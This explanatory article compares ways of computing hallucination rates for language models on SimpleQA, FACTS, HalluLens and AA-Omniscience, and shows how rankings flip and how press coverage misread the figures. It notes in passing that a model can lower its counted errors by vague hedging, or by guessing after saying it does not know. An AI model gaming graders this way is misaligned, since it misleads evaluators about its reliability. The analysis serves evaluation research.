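# How answer rates and claim counts change hallucination rate comparisons between AI models

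## How answers to factual questions are graded and counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements that read like true ones. Researchers and AI companies call these statements hallucinations and compare models by their hallucination rate. This rate is the number of wrong answers or false statements divided by some total, but there is no agreed total. A model that answers every question has more chances to be wrong than one that often replies "I don't know", and a long answer contains more statements that could be false than a short one. The choice of total can therefore decide which of two models looks more reliable. This is easiest to see with short factual questions, because each has a single right answer that a grader can check the response against.

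### Hallucinations and closed-book questions

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, which is similar but also includes responses that are misleading but not false.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it referred to output that had nothing to do with the source text. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it happened to be true. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out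 that a summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on open questions might not. They propose treating a claim as false only relative to a stated reference. When a question comes with no document, the reference is the real world. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim is false because the official record shows that Jon Fosse won. The answer is still wrong if the same sentence includes a true remark about Murakami's themes.

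For factual questions, a hallucination is a false factual statement presented as true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this usage in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta. They imagine a model with training data up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris, but the model's answer agrees with its training data, so they would call it a failure of factuality. They reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. The distinction matters to developers deciding what to fix, but a grader who sees only a question, a reference answer and a response cannot tell the two failures apart, and most published rates come from such graders.

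Most of these tests use closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, without search or documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, comparing the model to a student in a closed-book exam. They also complained that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that models with tools such as search scored nearly perfectly, while the best of them got only a little over half of the same questions right without tools. A closed-book error rate therefore reflects a model's memory and its tendency to guess, and it poorly predicts how often a chatbot with web search will be wrong.

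### SimpleQA

The standard test of this kind is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira).

Human annotators wrote the questions. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer, a web page to support it, and wording that would keep the answer fixed over time. Annotators had to ask "what year" or "what date" because "when" was too loose. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, which rules out most cases like the Olympics one. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed.

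The questions also had to be hard. While writing each question, an annotator looked at four responses from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the project, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says that most questions had to induce hallucinations from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Abstentions did not count as wrong answers, so a question would have been rejected if all four responses said they did not know.

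An error rate on SimpleQA thus covers only questions that at least one OpenAI model had already answered falsely. Researchers can use it to compare models, though the filter may have been harder on OpenAI's own models than on others. Wei and colleagues took the modest scores of Anthropic's Claude models as a sign that the questions were hard for all models. The error rate gives very little information about how often a model is wrong on the questions people ordinarily ask.

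Some of the reference answers are faulty. When a third annotator answered a random 1,000 of the questions, about 3% had a real problem, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. Even a model that answered every question correctly would therefore have a few answers marked wrong. Haas and colleagues at Google later found other weaknesses, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and cut the set to a cleaner 1,000 questions.

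### The three grades

A second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", the name alone is correct, and so is a longer reply that adds the minutes of his goals.

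A response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", then "Virgil van Dijk" and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" are both incorrect. A response that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, but that the model is not totally sure, is also incorrect.

All other responses count as "not attempted", meaning they neither give the full reference answer nor contradict it. Examples include "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up on the internet.

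The grader ignores stated doubt and judges only the answer that comes with it. Its instructions count a response as correct if it gives the names of Barack Obama's two daughters and adds that it would need to double-check them. A tentative wrong guess likewise counts the same as a confident wrong answer. This fits a little awkwardly with OpenAI's own 2025 post, which describes a hallucination as an answer that is both untrue and confident.

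Wei and colleagues read 100 responses of each grade and disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300, so the grades are mostly uncontroversial. The difficult cases are between incorrect and not attempted, and hallucination rates depend on how those cases are graded. If a model is asked for the daughters' names and replies only "Malia", its answer is graded incorrect. If it adds that it is unsure of the other name, the answer is graded not attempted. Similarly, if the reference answer is 120,000, "100,000" is incorrect but "around 100,000" is not attempted. A model can therefore lower its count of wrong answers by being vague, without saying that it does not know.

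Later graders have also changed which answers count as incorrect. Under the original instructions, a response that lists several possible answers without settling on one is incorrect. Haas and colleagues count it as not attempted. If a model answered one question in twenty this way, its error rate would be five percentage points lower under the newer rule for the same output. They also loosened the grading of numbers by giving each numerical answer an explicit acceptable range, so 8,333 United Nations volunteers is now accepted where the reference is 8,282. SimpleQA's three grades are still in use, though not always with the same wording. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters, lists incomplete answers as incorrect, while the original definition would count an incomplete answer as not attempted if it contradicted nothing.

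### One set of grades, several rates

After grading, each model has separate counts of correct answers, incorrect answers, and questions it did not attempt. All the rates for short answers are calculated from these three counts.

Let A be the attempt rate, the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer, right or wrong. Let P be the share of those attempts that are correct. Accuracy, the share of all questions the model gets right, is A times P. Wrong answers make up A(1 − P) of all questions, and abstentions make up the remaining 1 − A. The three error rates all have the number of wrong answers as their numerator and differ only in their denominators.

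| Measure | Calculation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | AP |
| Error rate per question | wrong ÷ all questions | A(1 − P) |
| Error rate per attempt | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 1 − P |
| Error rate when not correct | wrong ÷ (wrong + not attempted) | A(1 − P) / (1 − AP) |

The error rate per question falls whenever a model replaces a wrong answer with an abstention, and it is zero for a model that never answers. The formula for the error rate per attempt doesn't include A, but A still affects the rate indirectly, because a model that answers only when its confidence is high will usually have a higher P.

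The error rate when not correct is 100% for any model that always answers and makes at least one mistake, because setting A to 1 turns the formula into (1 − P) / (1 − P). A model that answers all of 100 questions has a rate of 100% whether it gets 99 of them right or only one.

Each of these error rates has been published as a hallucination rate. OpenAI's 2025 post uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers per question. Bang and colleagues report a "hallucination rate, when not refused", which is wrong answers per attempt. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, and the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same definition. The test also has a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when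 the reference answer is 24.8. These answers count in the denominator of the rate but not the numerator, so the formula in the table matches the test's figures exactly only when no answer gets that grade.

These rates are easy to confuse. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Artificial Analysis hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but the rate actually covers only the questions that a model did not get right. The article reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The 88% cannot be a rate per attempt either, because a model that gets 54% of all questions right gets at least 54% of its attempts right. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get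 right, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions, less than half the 88% that the article's definition implies.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a test has 100 questions, and two models know the answers to the same 40. When either model guesses on one of the other 60, it has a one in six chance of being right.

The first model guesses on all 60, adding 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The second guesses on 12, gets 2 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 48.

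| | Guesses on all 60 | Guesses on 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 42 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 48 |
| Attempt rate | 100% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 42% |
| Error rate per question | 50% | 10% |
| Error rate per attempt | 50% | 19% |
| Error rate when not correct | 100% | 17% |

The second model's three error rates are its 10 wrong answers divided by all 100 questions, by the 52 it attempted, and by the 58 it did not get right. The two models have the same knowledge and the same best guesses, and differ only in how often they answer when unsure. This makes the first model's error rate five times the second's per question, about two and a half times per attempt, and nearly six times per question not answered correctly.

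The second model does better on all three error rates, but the first has higher accuracy because guessing brought it eight more right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme pair. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure, and it outscores A on any test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On the invented test, a model like A would answer only the 40 questions it knew, so it would have an error rate of 0% by every method but the lowest accuracy of the three models.

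## Wrong answers per question or per attempt

A question put to a model can get a right answer, a wrong answer or an "I don't know". The error rate per question estimates the chance of a wrong answer before the model responds. The error rate per attempt estimates that chance once the model has given an answer, which rules out "I don't know".

Both rates were in use before chatbots. Classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as medical scans into categories, can also decline a case when their confidence is low. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate among accepted predictions the "selective risk". They consider it useful for telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. To judge the system as a whole, they divide the same errors by all cases, including declined ones,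 and call the result the "generalized risk". People who compare language models disagree about which of the two should be called the "hallucination rate".

### The case for counting per question

The argument for counting per question is about harm. A false answer can mislead the person who receives it, while "I don't know" leaves them no worse informed. A model's hallucination rate should therefore fall when it abstains instead of giving a false answer.

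In OpenAI's 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues write that "errors are worse than abstentions" and describe abstaining as part of humility, one of OpenAI's core values. How much worse an error is depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up acronym expansion does less damage than a made-up elevator capacity limit.

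Their best evidence comes from two small reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tested both on SimpleQA without web access.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives wrong answers to nearly three times as many questions. For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more than o4-mini did, and gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If the two models knew the same things, o4-mini's 51 additional answers would have been right about 4% of the time, which seems too rarely to be useful.

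Kalai and colleagues report that the newer model becomes the more accurate of the two when the prompt states how answers will be scored. This suggests that its lower accuracy on the ordinary test came from withholding answers rather than from knowing less, although the two models don't know exactly the same things.

The difference in false answers per question matters to a company choosing which model to release. If users asked each model a million questions as hard as SimpleQA's, o4-mini would give about 750,000 false answers and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 260,000. Their error rates per attempt, 76% and 54%, are much closer.

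### The case for counting per attempt

Someone who has just received an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini needs to know that 54% of the model's answers on SimpleQA were false. The questions it declined for other people don't help this person. Kalai and colleagues count errors per question, but even they write in their 2025 paper that reducing hallucinations means giving more weight to the accuracy of a model's output than to how comprehensive it is. The accuracy of the answers a model gives is a per-attempt measure.

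Bang and colleagues count wrong answers per attempt in HalluLens, and they view abstention less favorably than OpenAI does. One of their tests has 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia articles, with a new set for each evaluation. They assume that the tested models saw Wikipedia in training, so they expect an ideal model to answer every question. They record each abstention as a "false refusal", meaning that the model failed to recall something it had the chance to learn. Because an abstention gives the user no false information, they leave it out of the hallucination rate and report it separately.

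Another advantage of the error rate per attempt is that a model can't lower it by abstaining at random. Suppose a model withholds about half its answers at random. It will give about half as many wrong answers and half as many right ones. Its error rate per question will fall by about half, even though it is no better at identifying which answers are wrong. Its error rate per attempt will stay about the same, and will fall only if the model withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

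The figures for the two small models and five others first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of GPT-5. The card describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, but the "hallucination rate" in its results is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's rounded figures in the first two.

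| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Attempt rate | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 48% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 95% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 93% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 96% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |

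The smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, has a lower published hallucination rate than the full-sized gpt-5-thinking. But nearly three in four of the answers it gives are false, compared with about two in five for the larger model. Of the seven models, it has the second-lowest rate of wrong answers per question and the second-highest per attempt.

### SimpleQA's first results

The same thing had already happened in 2024, when Wei and colleagues published all three grades for eight models. Those models are long out of date, but readers can use the complete grades to calculate both rates and see exactly where they differ.

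| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61.1% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 88.7% |
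| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was wrong on 19.6% of the questions, about a third of GPT-4o's rate of 60.8%. But Haiku attempted only a quarter of the questions, and 20.6% of its attempts were right. Wei and colleagues report that 38.0% of GPT-4o's attempts were right. (That figure must be slightly off, because GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of all questions, and the grades in the table work out to 38.6% of attempts.) An answer from GPT-4o was nearly twice as likely to be right as one from Haiku, even though Haiku had presumably kept to the questions it found easier.

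If GPT-4o withheld about two thirds of its answers at random, like the coin-tossing model, its error rate per question would fall to Haiku's 19.6%. It would still be right on about 12% of all questions, compared with Haiku's 5%. Haiku's low error rate per question therefore comes from how seldom it answered. gpt-5-thinking-mini, however, still does better than o4-mini in the same comparison. If o4-mini withheld answers at random until it was wrong on only 26% of questions, the same rate as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would be right on about 8%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%. OpenAI's example therefore shows a real improvement as well as fewer answers.

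In general, the two rates put a pair of models in opposite orders when the model that is wrong more often per attempt makes up for it by attempting fewer questions. Call the two attempt rates A₁ and A₂ and the two error rates per attempt e₁ and e₂, and let the first model be the worse one per attempt, so that e₁ is greater than e₂. Each model's error rate per question is its A times its e, so the first model will still have the lower one if

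A₁e₁ < A₂e₂, or equivalently A₁/A₂ < e₂/e₁.

For Haiku and GPT-4o, e₂/e₁ is 61.4/79.4, or about 0.77. Haiku would therefore give fewer wrong answers per question as long as it attempted fewer than 77% as many questions as GPT-4o, and it attempted 25% as many.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted fewer questions than GPT-4o and was wrong less often when it did attempt one, so its error rate is lower on both measures. Its lead is 25 percentage points per question and 6 per attempt. Claude 3 Opus leads GPT-4o by 24 points per question, but the two are practically level per attempt. Opus also has a lower error rate than o1-preview per question but a higher one per attempt.

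SimpleQA's filter against OpenAI models probably contributed to GPT-4o's high count of wrong answers, but Bang and colleagues found the same pattern with their Wikipedia questions, which did not go through that filter. Haiku declined 64% of them and GPT-4o declined 4%. Of the answers they gave, 51% of Haiku's and 45% of GPT-4o's were wrong, which comes to about 19% and 43% of all questions. GPT-4o did much better on these questions, which were easier than SimpleQA's, but it still had a lower error rate than Haiku per answer and a higher one per question.

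### Attempted accuracy in Google's FACTS suite

More recent models show the effect too. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four factuality tests from Google, one of them closed-book. The closed-book test has 2,104 trivia questions based on what users want to know, all with answers in Wikipedia. One example, from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

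These questions are also hard, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five openly downloadable models had all failed to answer correctly. They chose such models so that the filter would not depend on the commercial models they meant to compare. They grade answers as SimpleQA does, with small changes, including an extra grade for cases where the grader is unsure.

They rank models by accuracy but also publish "attempted accuracy", the share of attempts that were correct, and a "hedging rate", the share of questions not attempted. They explain that accuracy favors guessing and attempted accuracy favors hedging, using two OpenAI models as examples. GPT-5 hedged on 13.3% of the questions and got 64.3% of its attempts right. Its predecessor o3 hedged on only 1.9% and got 58.2% of its attempts right, but its accuracy across all questions was slightly higher, at 57.0% to GPT-5's 55.7%.

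GPT-5 has the lower error rate of the two both per question and per attempt, so this pair shows a conflict between accuracy and error rates. Other models on the same test show a conflict between the two error rates. The last two columns below come from the published percentages, and the wrong answers include any responses the grader was unsure about.

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts |
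|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-5 mini has the lowest error rate per question of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. It also has the second-lowest accuracy, and about half of the answers it gives are wrong. For every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gives about 6 more wrong answers than GPT-5 mini and 60 more right ones. Most users would surely prefer Gemini 3 Pro, unless a wrong answer would do them serious harm. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give wrong answers to about 35% of questions, but an answer from Claude 4 Sonnet is far more likely to be wrong.

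### How a useless model can get a perfect score

The simplest objection to counting wrong answers per question is that a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. On SimpleQA, it would beat every system in the tables above.

The error rate per question also counts right answers and abstentions the same way. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had abstained on every question it got right, its error rate per question would still be 26%, but its error rate per attempt would rise from 54% to 100%, because all its remaining answers would be wrong.

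An answer can also be missing for reasons other than an honest admission of ignorance. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies how language models refer to software packages that do not exist when they write code. It reports the share of all responses with at least one invented package, and the share of package references that are invented. When a model declines or returns no usable code, the first rate falls and the second does not change. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or returned no usable code in 1.27% of its responses, compared with 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini on its minimal reasoning setting. Suppose both models invented a package in 10% of the responses that did contain usable code. Their rates over all responses would be 9.9% and 6.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini would look safer because it produced usable code less often.

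Counting wrong answers per attempt is misleading when a model answers only a few easy questions. A model that answered one of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly and declined the rest would have a per-attempt error rate of 0%. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use a similar system to show that hallucinations are avoidable. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do arithmetic, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is never wrong, but it answers too few questions for most people to want it as an assistant.

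Real models show a weaker form of the problem. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that a classifier that declines more cases can have a lower error rate on those it accepts, but with lower coverage, the term classifier researchers use for the attempt rate. In the HalluLens results, Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate per attempt of 13 models, at 27%. It declined 57% of the questions and answered 32% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

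A subtler weakness of comparisons per attempt is that each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Bang and colleagues found that the Llama and Claude models abstained more often on obscure topics, so the questions they answered were easier on average than the whole test. They also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors when they answered questions on obscure topics. Someone with an obscure question should therefore expect a higher error rate from these two models than the published average.

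The per-attempt rate also becomes unstable when a model answers very few questions, because a single error in five answers makes the rate 20%. Traub and colleagues found a related problem with classifiers. To compare methods for deciding which cases to decline, researchers often average the selective risk over every possible confidence threshold. At the strictest thresholds the system accepts very few cases, so high-confidence errors count far too much in the average. When Traub and colleagues averaged the generalized risk instead, the ranking of the methods changed substantially on five of six datasets.

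Publishing the attempt rate next to the error rate reveals whether a model declines to answer or answers only easy questions. Bang and colleagues do this with their false refusal rate, and Cheng and colleagues with their hedging rate. The attempt rate also lets readers convert between errors per question and errors per attempt. For example, GPT-5 hedged on 13.3% of questions and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted, so it was right on about 56% of all questions and wrong on about 31%.

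## Wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right

When a model lacks the right answer to a question, it can give a wrong one or decline to answer. Errors per question and errors per attempt both depend partly on how often a model lacks the right answer, which happens less with models that have more knowledge. Artificial Analysis wanted its hallucination rate to measure only how a model responds in those cases, so it uses the error rate when not correct, which leaves out every question the model got right.

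In their November 2025 announcement, Jackson and colleagues describe this share as "how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge". They argue that a model should never make up a fact, but that in other work, such as writing new code, an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

The rate can also help in choosing a model for a chatbot with web search, which needs to recognize which questions to look up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low rate may suit such systems well, because they can send the questions they can't answer to a search tool. A model that guesses may never run the search.

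### The AA-Omniscience test

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. Examples include which type of error JavaScript throws when the delete operator is used on "super.prop", and which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

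An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. As with SimpleQA, the results therefore apply to difficult questions rather than everyday ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favor other models in the GPT-5 family.

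The prompt tells each model to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Without this instruction, a developer could object that the model guessed only because the test seemed to require an answer.

A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of responses with each of these grades. The rate is

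i / (p + i + a).

The boundary between "partial" and "incorrect" therefore affects the rate. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" is incorrect. If the reference answer is a profit of $28 million, "28.1 million" is partially correct, because it has more detail than the reference. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent, since "100.2 million" is fully correct when the reference is 100 million.

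The border between "incorrect" and "not attempted" probably matters more. One example in the instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy (the correct answer is Carl Ginet). The sample response is that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted. A model can therefore guess without being marked incorrect if it first states that it doesn't know.

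### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Haiku

Google released Gemini 3 Pro shortly after Artificial Analysis published the test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an accuracy of 53% for the model, the highest so far by 14 percentage points, and a hallucination rate of 88%. DeepLearning.AI's accuracy figure of 54% is for the same model. Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% but the lowest hallucination rate in the original paper, 26%.

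The published rate can be converted into the other two. Gemini 3 Pro did not get 47% of the questions right, and 88% of that group were wrong answers, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrong. The last two columns of the table below come from this calculation. They leave out partial answers, so an "attempt" here means a response that was either right or wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate when not correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts |
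|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 44% |

Haiku looks more than three times as reliable as Gemini 3 Pro by Artificial Analysis's rate. It also gives about half as many wrong answers per question, but 58% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 44% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Of the five models, Haiku has the lowest Artificial Analysis rate and Gemini 3 Pro the highest, but they swap places when wrong answers are measured as a share of answers given.

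Partial answers don't change this result. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest attempt rate in the paper was 42%, including partial answers. That model was probably Haiku, whose right and wrong answers add up to 38% of the questions. If so, about 4% of its responses were partially correct, and counting them as attempts would lower its error rate per attempt from 58% to about 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate would still be at least 41%, even if it attempted every question. The announcement also gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28%, which would make its answers look slightly worse.

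Haiku could get a low rate without answering many questions correctly, as long as it declined most of the questions it would have got wrong. Its position led simianwords, a user on the discussion site Hacker News, to suspect that something was wrong with the benchmark because "Haiku should not be that good".

Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, and Grok 4 has the lower error rate on all three measures. When two models have equal accuracy, the one with fewer wrong answers has the lower error rate whichever total the wrong answers are divided by, so the measures can rank two models differently only when their accuracy differs. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because its accuracy is 14 percentage points higher.

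### How journalists and bloggers read the rate

The Decoder defined the rate as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts". Every incorrect attempt is a false response, so this rate would always be 100%. The article correctly added that a high value indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance, but it made other mistakes. It put Haiku among the models with high knowledge and low reliability, the opposite of its place in the paper. It also gave GPT-5.1 the 39% accuracy and 81% hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues report for GPT-5. A model with those figures would have about 10 percentage points more wrong answers than right ones, but the article lists GPT-5.1 among the four models with more right answers than wrong.

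In December 2025, Artificial Analysis gave Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash a hallucination rate of 91%. In TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, Eric Hal Schwartz explained that the model made up an answer 91% of the time when it should have replied "I don't know", not that 91% of all its answers were false. But Schwartz also suggested that the model had never seen the answers to these questions in training, or that they had "no definitive public source". The answers were public, because Artificial Analysis took its questions from published sources, and the grades record only that the model didn't give those answers, not whether it had seen them in training.

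VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* made the same correction and pointed out that Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest accuracy of any model in the test. The published accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right, but the article explained it as being right "when it knows a query's answer", a measure that would be close to 100% for any model.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* concluded that the model produced "1.51 false-confident answers for every correct one". That number is 86 divided by 57, but the 57% is a share of all questions and the 86% is a share of the 43% that GPT-5.5 did not get right. The model therefore gave about 37 wrong answers for every 57 right ones, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

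arrowtsx (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, compared the 86% with 28% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and wrote that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more". The claim would be true of the number of wrong answers only if the two models had the same accuracy. If GLM-5.2 got 40% of the questions right, for example, it would be wrong on about 17% of them, and GPT-5.5 would have given a little over twice as many wrong answers.

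### Each model has its own leftover questions

When oshrimpton (2026) posted that article to Hacker News, the user aesthesia replied with a hypothetical example of two models that each answer 100 questions. The first gets 50 right and 20 wrong and declines 30. The second gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines 60. Both give 20 wrong answers, but the first has a hallucination rate of 40% (20 of 50) and the second 25% (20 of 80). The second model's rate is lower because it has 30 fewer right answers and 30 more abstentions. Another user, grayhatter, objected that a person who receives 40 answers from the second model, 20 of them wrong, faces an error rate of 50%, and called it "malicious" to present this as 25%.

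That accusation goes too far, since Artificial Analysis publishes its definition and also reports accuracy. But the example shows a problem with choosing between models by the rate alone. In another Hacker News comment, aesthesia pointed out that the rate is not the chance of getting a hallucination in everyday use. That chance also depends on how often the model lacks the answer and how closely a person's questions resemble those in the test.

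The questions a model did not get right also differ from model to model. Gemini 3 Pro's 88% is a share of about 2,800 questions, and Haiku's 26% is a share of about 5,000. The user in-silico suggested that this might be unfair to the stronger model. If a model gets all but the hardest questions right, the remaining ones may be those where a wrong answer is hardest to notice. A weaker model's remaining questions include many easier ones, where it may be easier for the model to detect that it lacks the answer.

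This is plausible, but the opposite could also happen. Bang and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models abstained more often on obscure topics, so a model left with only obscure questions might decline more of them. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that neither model got right. Artificial Analysis could make this comparison from its grades, but readers can't make it from the published percentages.

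### The same rate with fewer errors

A company can also reduce a model's wrong answers without improving its hallucination rate. Suppose Google raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 68% and the model still gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions. It would be wrong on 28% of all questions instead of 41%, a drop of about a third, but its hallucination rate would still be 88%.

The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was no higher than Grok 4's 39%, so it must have been wrong on more than half of all questions. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 41%, an improvement that the hallucination rate doesn't show.

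OpenAI's models are an even clearer case. Between GPT-5 (high) and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, even though wrong answers fell from about 49% to 37% of all questions, and from about 56% to 39% of attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* called the new model "more like a step backward" in knowing when to admit uncertainty. That fairly describes how it handled the questions it couldn't answer, but a person using it would still have received fewer false answers than from GPT-5.

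### Separating guessing from knowledge

The best defense of the rate is that this insensitivity to accuracy is deliberate. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions. It guesses on a share g of the others, and each guess has a chance q of being right. Its wrong answers then make up (1 − k)g(1 − q) of all questions, and the questions it does not get right make up (1 − k)(1 − gq). Dividing the first by the second gives

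g(1 − q) / (1 − gq).

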